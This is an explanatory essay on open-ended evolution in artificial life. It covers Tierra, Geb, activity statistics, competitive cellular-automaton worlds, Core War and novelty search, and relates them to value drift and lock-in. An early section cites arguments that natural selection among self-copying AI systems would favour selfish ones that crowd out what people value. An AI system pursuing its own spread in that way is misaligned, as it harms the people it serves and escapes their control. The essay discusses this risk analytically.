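# Open-ended novelty without competitive fitness in artificial life

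## What it means to remove competitive fitness

Artificial life is a field that studies living processes by building systems, mostly in software, that behave in similar ways. One of its oldest goals is open-ended evolution, a process that keeps producing new forms. Life on Earth appears to have done this for about four billion years. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone. By contrast, Taylor (2015) judged in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* that most artificial evolutionary systems soon stop producing anything qualitatively new.

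Artificial life systems meant to keep producing new forms usually make individuals compete. The designer either scores them and lets the best reproduce, or leaves them to compete for scarce space or energy. Some researchers have instead removed parts of this competition to see whether new forms keep appearing.

Their results bear on what could happen if AI systems copy themselves, or companies copy them, and the versions that spread fastest replace the rest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in any environment: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants propagate at different rates. The individuals need not be alive, and the winners need not be anything people would want. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the winning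 AI systems would tend to be selfish. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom describes a possible outcome in which complex and intelligent forms of organisation keep appearing while every form of being that we care about gradually disappears. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes what it takes for future intelligent life to reproduce (its fitness function).

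Bostrom's scenario is an extreme case of value drift, a change in a population's values that nobody chose or endorsed. Stopping the competition carries the opposite risk, value lock-in, in which some set of values can no longer change. Lock-in used to be difficult because copying was imperfect. *AGI and lock-in*, co-written by Carl Shulman and the physicist Jess Riedel, points out that people at first could preserve information only by handing it down from generation to generation, which inevitably corrupted it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve entire minds. *What is lock-in* includes a definition by Riedel, under which the values of a single AGI decision-maker are locked in if it stands at the highest level of world order and its values do not change over time. A global policy that controls who may reproduce is a step toward such a decision-maker, though not the same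 thing.

Research on open-ended evolution raises the possibility that a population can keep producing new forms without competition over who reproduces. If it can, then perhaps AI systems and people could also stop competing and still have values and a culture that develop. Whether the analogy holds depends on what each experiment removed, and "without competitive fitness" can mean at least four different things.

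### A population of melodies

A small example can show the difference. A computer stores a hundred melodies, each made of sixteen notes chosen from twelve pitches. In every round, the program fills a hundred new places with copies of the old melodies, then erases the old set. It occasionally copies a note incorrectly.

The melodies show variation because they differ from one another, and inheritance because each copy resembles its original and keeps earlier mistakes. This leaves open how the program picks the melodies to copy.

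Suppose first that the computer fills each of the hundred places by copying a melody at random, with equal chances for each melody regardless of how it sounds. A given melody then has a probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, of leaving no copy, while others leave two or three. The population still changes, and on average it takes about two hundred rounds until every melody in the computer descends from a single one of the original hundred. By symmetry, each of the hundred has a one per cent chance of being that ancestor. Change that comes from chance copying and mutation, with no type favoured, is called drift.

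Now suppose the program copies melodies that end on their opening note 10 per cent more often than the others. If each type starts with half of the places, after fifty rounds the favoured type outnumbers the other by 1.1<sup>50</sup> to 1, or about 117 to 1, ignoring chance and copying errors. It then holds about 99 of the hundred places. This is selection, because an inherited feature systematically affects how many copies are made of each type. Biologists call that number the type's reproductive fitness.

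Value drift is broader than drift in this technical sense. If the melodies stood for values, both random copying and selection for a feature nobody had chosen would produce value drift. The scenarios that worry Hendrycks and Bostrom involve this kind of selection.

### Four things a designer can take away

In the most competitive arrangement, the designer wants to evolve a particular folk song, counts how many notes of each melody match it, and copies only the ten closest melodies. This count is a fitness function, a score set by the designer that determines which individuals reproduce.

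The designer can drop the folk song as the target and have the program copy the ten melodies least like the rest. The program still ranks the melodies against one another, applies a cut-off, and gives some of them many copies and most of them none. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a search method that works this way, called novelty search. Its only objective is to find behaviour unlike what came before, and the highest scorers still breed.

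An objective can also be missing because nobody scores anything. If melodies vary in length, each copies itself repeatedly at the same number of notes per second, and the round ends when the hundred places are full, then an eight-note melody makes two copies in the time a sixteen-note melody makes one. Short melodies crowd out long ones, although nobody chose to favor them. Taylor calls this intrinsic selection, as opposed to the extrinsic selection imposed by a fitness function. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes the same situation in Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, where the fitness function emerges from the environment and the other agents. *Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, likewise describes Tierra, an early world of self-copying computer programs, as free of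 any explicit fitness function, and its programs compete fiercely. A system without a designer's objective can therefore still be fully Darwinian. This sense of lacking an objective is the least helpful for AI, since self-copying systems could compete without anyone writing a fitness function.

To remove the ranking as well, the program can apply one fixed test, such as allowing no note more than twice in a row, and then choose which melodies to copy at random, with equal chances, from all those that pass. Such a test is called a minimal criterion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes it as a binary survival threshold, viable or not, that provides no gradient to climb. The designer still chooses the test, but there is nothing to maximise. Selection remains because melodies that fail leave no descendants. It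 also favours melodies that are less likely to fail when copied with errors. A melody full of repeated pairs is one wrong note away from failing, and many of its faulty copies will fail, whereas a melody with no repeats can absorb a mistake. Over several rounds, melodies without repeats leave more descendants, even though the test gives no credit for passing by a wide margin.

Removing the test as well brings back the random draw. A melody's properties no longer affect its chances of being copied. Differential reproduction still occurs, with some melodies leaving three copies and others none, but only by chance.

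The last step is to remove differential reproduction. Every melody leaves exactly one copy in each round, so no line spreads at the expense of another and none dies out. The hundred lines change only through copying errors, each independently of the others. If copying were perfect, they would never change, which is the melodic version of lock-in.

| Which melodies the program copies | Designer's objective | Ranking | Test | Differential reproduction |
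|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten closest to a target song | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The ten least like the rest | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Whichever fill the places fastest | no | in effect | in effect | yes |
| A fair draw among those that pass a fixed test | no | no | yes | yes |
| A fair draw among all | no | no | no | yes, by chance |
| Each one exactly once | no | no | no | no |

Researchers who write that a system works "without fitness" may mean any row below the first. An experiment in the second row gives little evidence about what would happen in the fifth.

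### Two definitions of open-endedness

The definition of success also matters. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), Standish summed up the problem as finding the conditions under which an evolutionary system will "continue to produce novel forms". By this definition, continued novelty is enough. Standish remarked that most people equate open-endedness with growing complexity, although the two seem different.

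Bedau and Packard's older definition requires adaptive innovation that does not stop. Bedau and colleagues classify long-term evolution by whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded, using statistics that track how long inherited types persist. Only the unbounded class is open-ended in their sense. They placed the fossil record of roughly the last half-billion years in that class, but Echo never reached it.

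Their method includes a model of drift, a "neutral shadow" that they ran alongside each run of Echo. Whenever a creature was born in Echo, a randomly chosen parent reproduced in the shadow, and whenever one died in Echo, a random creature died in the shadow. The mutation rate was the same in both. The shadow creatures had no location, ate nothing and never met. This is the fair draw among all melodies, except that competition in Echo set the timing of births and deaths. The shadow often held more genotypes than Echo did, because selection was not removing them, and each mutation added a genotype that had not existed before. Yet every shadow run was classified as having no adaptive activity.

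That outcome follows partly from how adaptive activity is defined. Bedau and colleagues count activity as adaptive only when it exceeds that of a neutral shadow. A system that only drifts is equivalent to its own shadow, so it shows no excess and cannot meet the adaptive definition, however long it runs. It can easily meet the other definition. There are 12<sup>16</sup> possible sixteen-note melodies, roughly 180 million billion, so a hundred drifting melodies would not run out of new ones in any practical length of time.

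Whether that novelty deserves the name depends on who is judging. Standish's own measure of complexity gives a reason to doubt it, because it assigns zero to random strings on the ground that a human reader takes them all for the same gibberish. Packard and colleagues discuss a very simple system by Hintze that endlessly generates new entities, all statistically much alike, and they call the resulting diversity trivial. The adaptive definition also admits a trivial case. Taylor and colleagues report that at a 2015 workshop in York, Alastair Channon pointed out that strings of bits in an environment that favours longer strings will keep evolving new adaptive traits forever. He wanted to require accumulated adaptive success as well. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued at the same meeting that unbounded novelty is sufficient.

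Researchers still disagree about whether open-endedness requires adaptation. The York participants listed "adaptive novelty" first among the kinds of open-endedness. Packard and colleagues replaced it with "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions", conceded that "interesting" is vague and subjective, and reported no consensus among themselves about the best categories. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) quotes a definition that requires new kinds of adaptive responses to new kinds of adaptive challenges, and says the debate continues. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also finds no full consensus. It aims only for novelty, meaning that a system should keep generating new structures or behaviours without settling into a fixed or repeating state. Lehman and Stanley, who side with Standish, acknowledge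 that the adaptive notion is more commonly accepted. They hoped that a simpler process might capture the spirit of a dynamic that looks adaptive.

The choice of definition matters for the question about values, but neither definition tests whether the new forms are worth having. A culture whose customs changed only through miscopying would be open-ended by Standish's definition and stagnant by Bedau and Packard's, and most people would probably agree with Bedau and Packard. But "adaptive" in their definition means good at persisting, so Bostrom's scenario, in which ever more capable organisations replace everything we care about, would qualify as unbounded adaptive innovation.

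### Whether complexity needs selection

A dispute in biology underlies the two definitions. Organisms, or at least the most complex ones, have become more complex over the history of life, and biologists disagree about whether selection explains this.

Lehman and Stanley review what they call a growing yet controversial view among researchers that selection mostly does not drive the rise in complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that maximum complexity rises because lineages drift at random away from a lower limit. A cell needs some minimum of parts to reproduce, so lineages can become more complex without limit but cannot become simpler than that minimum.

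In the version where each melody leaves exactly one copy, suppose the melodies start very short and each copying adds or removes one note with equal probability, except that a melody must keep at least one note. The typical length then grows as the square root of the number of rounds, reaching about 100 notes after 10,000 rounds and about 200 after 40,000. The record length keeps rising, while lengths near the minimum remain the most common. No rule favours long melodies, and there is no selection at all because every melody leaves exactly one copy.

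Others in the group go further than Gould. The biologist Michael Lynch argues that selection pressure does not in general explain innovation and that his colleagues neglect processes that selection does not drive. Daniel McShea takes a similar view. Thomas Miconi, who works in artificial life, sees selection as a restriction because it confines the search to the neighbourhood of individuals that already do well. Karl Sigmund, an evolutionary game theorist, argues that an improvement sometimes requires several harmful changes first, and that strong selection removes every lineage that starts to make them. Hamidi and Deacon, who cite Lynch, write that drift and relaxed selection "appear necessary" to explain the rising complexity of life.

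Taylor takes the opposing view, that a system needs a drive to keep exploring and that "to create *any* drive in the system at all, selection pressure must exist". For the drive to last, what counts as an advantage has to keep changing. This happens in nature because each organism's environment consists largely of other evolving organisms. Arms races between them can increase complexity. Some biologists make selection part of the definition of innovation. Hochberg and colleagues, whose work Packard and colleagues summarise, count a novelty as an innovation only if it has positive fitness.

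Evidence from digital organisms does not clearly support either side. Standish measured complexity in a run of Tierra that allotted computing time in proportion to an organism's size, so that long programs were not penalized. Programs grew from 80 instructions to 526. Their complexity, which he estimated from how much of a program could mutate without changing how it interacted with the others, showed no increase over the run. One 80-instruction program from the start scored about 70, while the types that first appeared late in the run mostly scored between 26 and 44. The extra length was mostly padding. This gives reason to doubt that the lengthening melodies are a good model of how eyes and brains came about. It is also a difficulty for Taylor's side, because Tierra's programs competed throughout, though Taylor accepts that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction are not sufficient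 for open-endedness. Complexity did rise in Avida, a similar system, when Christoph Adami's group rewarded organisms with computing time for solving a sequence of arithmetical tasks. But those tasks were objectives set by a designer, which an open-ended system is above all supposed to do without.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gould's wall explains a rising maximum in some count of parts, whether or not those parts do anything. Taylor wants organisms that meet new challenges. The two are compatible if drift supplies intermediate forms that selection would have removed, and selection later keeps the ones that turn out to be useful. Hamidi and Deacon defend a similar view, describing adaptation as two engines running together, one that optimises and one that diversifies. According to *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024), how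 closely novelty, complexity and adaptation are related remains an open question. If the mixed view is right, a population without selection would accumulate raw material indefinitely, but nothing would preferentially preserve the useful forms.

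## Tierra, Geb and later worlds where organisms do compete

If selection preserves useful forms, a world full of competition should keep innovating. Researchers have built such worlds since about 1990. How they turned out matters for judging worlds without competition, because a population loses innovation when competition is removed only if competition would have sustained it.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves. They compete for processor time, which Ray likened to energy, and for memory, which he likened to space. The memory, or "soup", holds 60,000 instructions.

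Ray wrote the first program, which is 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running as a separate program. Making one copy takes a little over 800 processor steps. After about 400,000 steps, the soup contains about 375 programs and is 80 per cent full. From then on, there is room for new programs only because others die.

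Each program waits in a queue for a short turn on the processor. Ray could make all turns equally long, which favours short programs because they finish a copy sooner, or make them proportional to program size, which favours neither short nor long programs. When the soup is too full, Tierra deletes the program at the front of a second queue. New programs join this queue at the back and tend to move forward when they make errors. Programs that copy themselves quickly and with few errors leave more descendants, although nobody scores them. Variation comes from random changes to single bits, which occur about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and also at a slower background rate.

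Parasites arose in Tierra from a one-bit mutation. Tierra's programs locate parts of their own code by searching for short patterns. In Ray's program, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. The mutation turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation finds the end pattern in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

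In Tierra, a program can produce a short offspring that lacks a copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting each other, so they can still read and run each other's code. The short program searches nearby memory for a neighbour's copying routine and runs it. This parasite does the neighbour no direct harm, but it is the stronger competitor for processor time and memory. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps.

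Programs of 79 instructions that resisted the 45-instruction parasite then spread, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get past their resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of close relatives. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved in this population, and cheaters then invaded the groups. Ray had designed none of this into the first program, and he described the result as open-ended evolution.

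Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, writes that Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on, but that after a while no further significant innovations appeared. According to Taylor, this failure, in Tierra and in other systems, gave rise to research on open-ended evolution.

Tierra's rule against overwriting may be part of the explanation. In Core War, an earlier programming game, programs could overwrite each other freely, and Taylor regards Tierra's protection as the critical decision that let evolution continue for a long time. But because programs could only exploit a neighbour's code and not damage it, the protection also limited the kinds of interaction that could evolve, and therefore the pressure to keep changing. The simulated processor is a further limit, because it interprets every instruction in the same fixed way and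 cannot itself evolve.

### Measuring adaptive activity

Whether a world has stopped innovating is partly a matter of judgement. Bedau and Packard developed activity statistics to try to measure it. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) set out a recent version in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*.

The researcher chooses what to count as a component, which can be a gene, an individual or a species. A component earns one point for every time step in which it exists somewhere in the population, and its score falls to zero when it disappears. The total activity is the sum of the scores of all surviving components. The idea is that useful components persist and so collect points.

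Components can also persist by luck. To correct for this, the researcher runs a neutral shadow, with random births and deaths, like the one that Bedau and colleagues ran alongside Echo. A component's adaptive activity rises by one for each step in which it exists only in the real run, falls by one for each step in which it exists only in the shadow, and stays the same when it exists in both. The shadow would diverge far from the real population if left alone, so the researcher resets it to match at intervals, for example every 1,000 steps.

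In the melody program, the components could be opening notes. Suppose the program favours some melodies over others, runs for ten rounds alongside a shadow, and produces this record:

| Opening note | Rounds present, real run | Rounds present, shadow | Activity after round 10 | Adaptive activity after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1–10 | 1–4 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| D | 1–10 | 1–10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
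| E | 1–3 | 1–8 | 0 (extinct) | 0 (extinct) |
| F | 7–10 | never | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| G | 8–10 | 5–10 | 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

The total activity is 27, but the total adaptive activity is only 7, and the median over the four surviving notes is 2. A component becomes significant when its adaptive activity exceeds the size of the most negative value, which here is 3. C passed that mark in round 8, and F passes it in round 10. The new activity in round 10, which measures innovation, is therefore F's 4 points divided by the four surviving notes, or 1.

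A system counts as unbounded if its total and median adaptive activity keep growing and its new activity stays above zero. The last condition is essential because a completely frozen population would look unbounded by total activity alone. If the same four notes survived forever and no others appeared, total activity would still rise by four points every round.

D survived all ten rounds but scored zero because it also survived in the shadow. The subtraction deliberately removes novelty due to drift, so the statistics measure only what selection adds.

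### Geb's pass

Geb, a world built by Alastair Channon, is the best-known success. Its agents have variable-length genomes, are controlled by neural networks and fight one another. As in Tierra, selection comes from the other inhabitants, and no fitness function scores them. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that Geb showed unbounded activity and was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

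He then looked for weaknesses in the test and mainly criticized how it corrected for the shadow. In *Improving and still passing the ALife test* he introduced a new correction, which subtracts the shadow's activity component by component, as in the melody example. Geb passed again, and Channon (2006) concluded that Geb exhibits open-ended evolution.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Geb's results. Channon designed the world and both ran and revised the test, although he also published the test's faults. No finite run can prove that a curve will keep rising. The statistics show that new components arrive and persist, but not whether they do anything remarkable. Nine years after Channon's 2006 paper, Taylor placed Geb among the systems that evolve more complex information processing, but argued that some of life's most important innovations were instead new ways of sensing and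 acting on the world. He thought no artificial system had yet evolved new forms so interesting that a researcher would be unwilling to switch it off.

Geb is still the best evidence that competition can keep adaptive novelty going in software, but it is a rare case. The same family of statistics showed strong upward trends in the fossil record, but not in three other competitive worlds, Evita, Bugs and Echo.

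### The Tree of Life Simulation

In March 2026, de Pinho and Sinapayen applied the test to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen had written to study how species split. It runs on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where a central area keeps producing agents with random traits. Most die without offspring, but after a few hundred steps some clone themselves and begin an unbroken chain of generations.

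Agents gain energy by eating each other. An agent inherits a speed, a maximum energy, a lifespan, an age of maturity, the number of offspring it can have at once and the energy it spends on each. It also inherits sensors, each of which detects agents whose value for one trait is within five units of a set value. If an agent detects another in the same cell and has more energy, it eats the other. If it has less, both lose energy. Half of all clones are mutants, and each trait of a mutant has a 60 per cent chance of changing.

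De Pinho and Sinapayen defined a component as one value of one trait, such as a speed of 3, and ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. They followed a procedure Channon proposed in 2024. Its first criterion is that total activity, before any correction for the shadow, keeps growing. Total activity kept growing in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. Since a frozen population would also meet this criterion, the growth in those 8 runs is weak evidence of innovation.

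None of the runs passed once the shadow was subtracted. Total and median adaptive activity did not grow in any run, and even declined. In the run that de Pinho and Sinapayen present as typical, both became negative. New activity stayed mostly zero. Negative values mean that many surviving trait values had spent more time in the shadow than in the real population. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection allowed more diversity. If so, competition was removing variants faster than chance would have, as it did in Echo.

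The result may depend on the choice of component. A trait value such as a speed of 3 can vanish and return by mutation, so it is a poor marker of lasting innovation. De Pinho and Sinapayen think the simulation might pass if they counted individuals or species instead. Other settings, such as a larger map, might also help. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged by eye whether each curve was bounded, which leaves some doubt about the first criterion, where they found eight runs unclear. Judging by eye matters less for the adaptive measures, where all 20 runs failed in the same way.

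### When competition freezes or converges

Tierra stopped producing new kinds of program, but its programs kept living and dying. Other competitive worlds can stop changing altogether. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri Dish cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step depending on their neighbours. Several neural networks act as rival species. Each proposes changes to the cells around it, and a cell's new state blends these proposals, weighted by how well each network attacks and defends. A network loses a cell when its share of that cell drops below 40 per cent. At regular intervals, each network adjusts itself to occupy more territory.

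Unless a designer chooses the settings carefully, such worlds often end in a frozen pattern, structureless noise, or one network holding every cell. Berdica and colleagues explain that once a pattern of interaction dominates, further learning tends to reinforce it. Each network improves only at holding territory, and nothing rewards it for trying something different.

One method keeps the competition between organisms and adds selection between worlds. It runs 30 worlds side by side and scores each on how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier worlds in an archive, and on how different it looks from the other 29. The visual comparison uses DINOv2, an image-recognition network. At intervals, the method deletes the lowest-scoring quarter of the worlds and replaces them with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter. Each copy inherits the original's grid state and everything its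 networks have learned.

Over 500 rounds of scoring, these worlds produced travelling spirals, clusters that shed smaller clusters, which settled distant territory, and shapes that moved across the grid. In the worlds with seven networks, several species coexisted at almost every step. The original version with fixed settings produced noise. A random search through the settings, using the same amount of computation, found some regular cycles. The average score fell at first and then rose steadily.

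Competition for territory alone does not explain this, since the baseline worlds had it too. The difference was that entire worlds were also ranked by novelty, using the same rule that copies the ten melodies least like the rest. Because every world had territorial competition, the experiment does not show whether the novelty ranking would have worked without it. The archive has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entries, so a world could in principle score well by returning to a behaviour that the archive no longer holds. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2 may also favour patterns that resemble natural images.

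Competition can also push separate populations toward the same behaviour. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, returned to Core War, where programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. Random mutations nearly always break Core War programs, so Kumar and colleagues had a language model write and edit them. In each round, their method searches for a program that does well in a battle with the champions of all previous rounds. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with rivals that are also evolving.

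Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program. They described each champion's behavior by its score against each of 317 human-written programs it had not faced before. Over the rounds, champions defeated or tied with a growing share of these programs. Champions from different runs also became more alike in their scores, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects.

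Selection for winning is a more likely cause of the convergence in behaviour than the language model's biases. The same model made the changes in all 96 runs, but if its biases were the cause, one would expect the code to have converged too, and it did not. The effect is also weak, appearing only as a statistical trend over many runs, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour only through results against a fixed set of opponents, so they would have missed any new tactic that left those results unchanged.

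Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because adding one champion changes a group of twenty opponents less than a group of two. Facing only the latest champion keeps the target moving, but it encourages cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A population in such a cycle keeps adapting but produces nothing new. Extending the history from one opponent to ten reduced cycles by 77 per cent, but a longer history also makes the target more stable.

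### Trivial novelty and unavoidable repetition

Even a competitive world that passes every proposed test may be dull. Hintze made this point in 2019 with a very simple system, which Packard and colleagues called trivial. As Taylor describes it, agents start at the centre of a grid and move according to their genomes, which are strings of the commands "left", "right" and "forward". An agent earns points for each square it crosses, but earns fewer if more agents cross the same square, so agents compete for uncrowded squares.

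The complexity of the genomes, measured by how far a standard program could compress them, grew exponentially, as did the differences between separate runs. Hintze claimed that the system met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier publications, including Taylor's. He admitted that the agents' behaviour was underwhelming and concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity more than it needed open-endedness for its own sake.

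Taylor replied that Hintze had misread some of his requirements. He argued that the system can only explore possibilities that were there from the start. The three commands always mean the same thing, and the grid has no physics that could give a path any further effect, so no discovery can open up a new range of possible behaviour. He contrasted this with agents that evolve in simulated physical environments, where a gene's effect depends on how the body it builds interacts with the world. The exchange shows that competition does not guarantee interesting novelty, and measures of complexity and diversity can keep rising without it.

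Any closed system that is finite and deterministic must eventually repeat itself, whether or not its organisms compete. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that a finite system has a finite number of possible states. If the system is also deterministic, each state has exactly one successor. The system must eventually return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats the same sequence forever. A row of ten cells, each either on or off, has 2<sup>10</sup> states, so under a fixed rule it must begin to repeat within 1,024 steps.

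The argument fails if something outside keeps disturbing the system or if chance plays a part, although a system driven by chance may still roughly repeat itself. Adams and colleagues therefore define open-ended evolution for a part of a larger system. The part must go longer without repeating than it could in isolation and follow a course that no fixed rule would produce in isolation. They tested three ways of letting a cellular automaton's rules change over time. Rules that changed in response to the automaton's own state met both conditions most often, and only these rules continued to do so as the system grew.

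The finite number of possible states does not explain why Tierra's programs stopped producing significant innovations, because they had visited only a negligible fraction of those states. The soup alone holds 300,000 bits, which gives 2<sup>300,000</sup> possible states, a number with more than 90,000 digits.

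## Novelty search in a robot maze

Unlike Tierra and Geb, novelty search scores every individual, but only for being different. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley proposed the method as a simpler way to achieve open-ended evolution than building a lifelike world. They also claimed that it could solve problems on which ordinary evolutionary search fails, and tested this with a simulated robot in a maze.

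### Deception and stepping stones

Suppose a researcher wants to evolve a controller that steers a robot to the exit of a maze. An obvious fitness function is how close the robot is to the exit when time runs out. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, robots that drive into the dead end score well. The correct route leads away from the exit at first, so a robot that has learned half of it may score worse than one stuck in the dead end. The program breeds from the high scorers, and the lineages that had begun to take the correct route die out.

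Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the fitness score will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. The robots that get partway along the real route are stepping stones, intermediate forms that make a later one reachable. A finger trap is deceptive in the same way. Pulling does not free your fingers, and to escape you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

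Lehman and Stanley argue that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because a designer can reward the stepping stones to a goal only if they are already known. Earlier researchers had tried to keep populations diverse, but the misleading score still guided the search. Others trained their systems on a graded series of tasks, which also requires knowing the stepping stones in advance.

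### The algorithm step by step

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show roughly in which direction the exit lies. A neural network turns these readings into steering and driving. The networks evolve by NEAT, an existing method that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. With a population of 250 networks, novelty search works as follows:

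1. Each network steers a robot through the maze for a fixed time.
2. The program describes the robot's behaviour by a short list of numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot ends up, and the route does not count.
3. The program scores that behaviour by its distance from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive.
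5. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations, and the cycle starts again.

The score in step 3 is the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, where the experimenter chooses *k*:

ρ(x) = (1/*k*) × [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(x, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

Here x is the new behaviour and μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are its nearest neighbours. Suppose that behaviours are points on a line, that earlier robots ended at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and that *k* is 2. For a candidate at 4, the two nearest points are 3 and 2, at distances of 1 and 2, so it scores 1.5. For a candidate at 7, they are 10 and 3, at distances of 3 and 4, so it scores 3.5. The candidate at 7 is more likely to reproduce, whether or not 7 is any closer to the exit. (In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which would give 2.5 and 12.5 and so favour isolated points even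 more.)

If the candidate at 7 enters the archive and another robot then ends at 7, the second robot's nearest neighbours are at distances of 0 and 3, so it scores only 1.5 for the same behaviour. Scores therefore fall wherever robots gather, and the population has to keep moving to score highly.

The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already visited. *BR-NS*, a 2021 paper on novelty search without an archive, reports that earlier searches comparing individuals only with the current population explored less reliably and covered behaviour space less evenly. But a fairly small archive may be enough. When Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to the latest 250 entries, all 40 runs on their harder maze succeeded, in about the same time as without the limit.

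Because the score contains no information about the exit, the program has to check separately whether any robot has reached it. Otherwise the search would continue after finding a solution.

### Results in the maze

Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT with identical settings. One ranked networks by how close to the exit the robot ended, one by novelty, and one by a random number. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

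| Maze | Ranked by novelty | Ranked by closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. The number varied greatly from run to run, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the hard maze, novelty search took 35,109 tests on average when it succeeded.

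Deception is defined in terms of failure, so calling the maze deceptive does not by itself explain why fitness-based search failed. Maps of the robots' end points give better evidence. In typical runs of fitness-based search, these points cluster around dead ends, while under novelty search they spread more evenly through the maze.

Random selection gives every robot an equal chance of being chosen, like the fair draw among all melodies in the first section. On the hard maze, it did about as poorly as fitness-based search. Removing the objective was therefore not enough to solve the maze. The large gain came from ranking robots by novelty instead.

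Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 without NEAT's built-in protection for unusual networks. According to Lehman and Stanley, he found that ranking by novelty alone reached a solution fastest, while combining novelty with closeness to the exit gave more exact solutions. This fits their concession that once a robot has roughly solved the maze, novelty search favours further improvement only if it also produces a new behaviour.

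### The maze without outer walls

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs (last row of the table).

The number line shows why. If robots can only stop between 1 and 10, no candidate can score above 3.5. If the line has no end, a candidate at 20 scores 13.5 and one at 100 scores 93.5. A robot outside the maze can earn a high score by driving a little farther than the others, or in a slightly different direction, without any skill at avoiding walls. In the enclosed maze, robots soon have visited the places that are easy to reach. After that, a robot can end somewhere new only if it can steer around obstacles, and a robot that steers well enough will eventually end at the exit.

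In this experiment, novelty led to competence only where the maze limited the easy ways of being different. Lehman and Stanley similarly conclude that in some domains novelty search needs limits on the possible behaviours to be efficient, and they suggest that a minimal criterion could supply these where the domain does not. They also point out that fitness-based search did no better in the open maze, since its 2 successes in 100 runs do not differ significantly from novelty search's 5. Opening the maze removed the advantage of novelty search, but closeness to the exit was still not a useful guide.

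### Changing what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley then went back to the enclosed hard maze and varied how the program described behaviour. They first made the description much longer by recording the robot's position up to 200 times along its route, which gives up to 400 numbers. The search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed, even though the space of possible behaviours was now vast. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to NEAT trying small networks first, because aimless, chaotic driving usually takes a complicated network. A simpler reason may also be that the robots could reach only a small part of the space, since positions recorded moments apart are nearly the same and walls rule out most combinations.

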